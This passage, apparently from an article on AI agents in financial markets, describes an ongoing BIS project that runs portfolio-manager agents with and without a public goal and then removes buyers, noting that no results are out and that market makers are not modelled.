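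This design could test some of Breeden's questions, for example by running the same agents with and without a public goal in their reward or instructions, then removing buyers from the market. The BIS lists the project as ongoing and has not announced any results. The project's agents are portfolio managers, so the results may reveal less about market makers, whose withdrawal caused much of the damage to individual shares in 2010.
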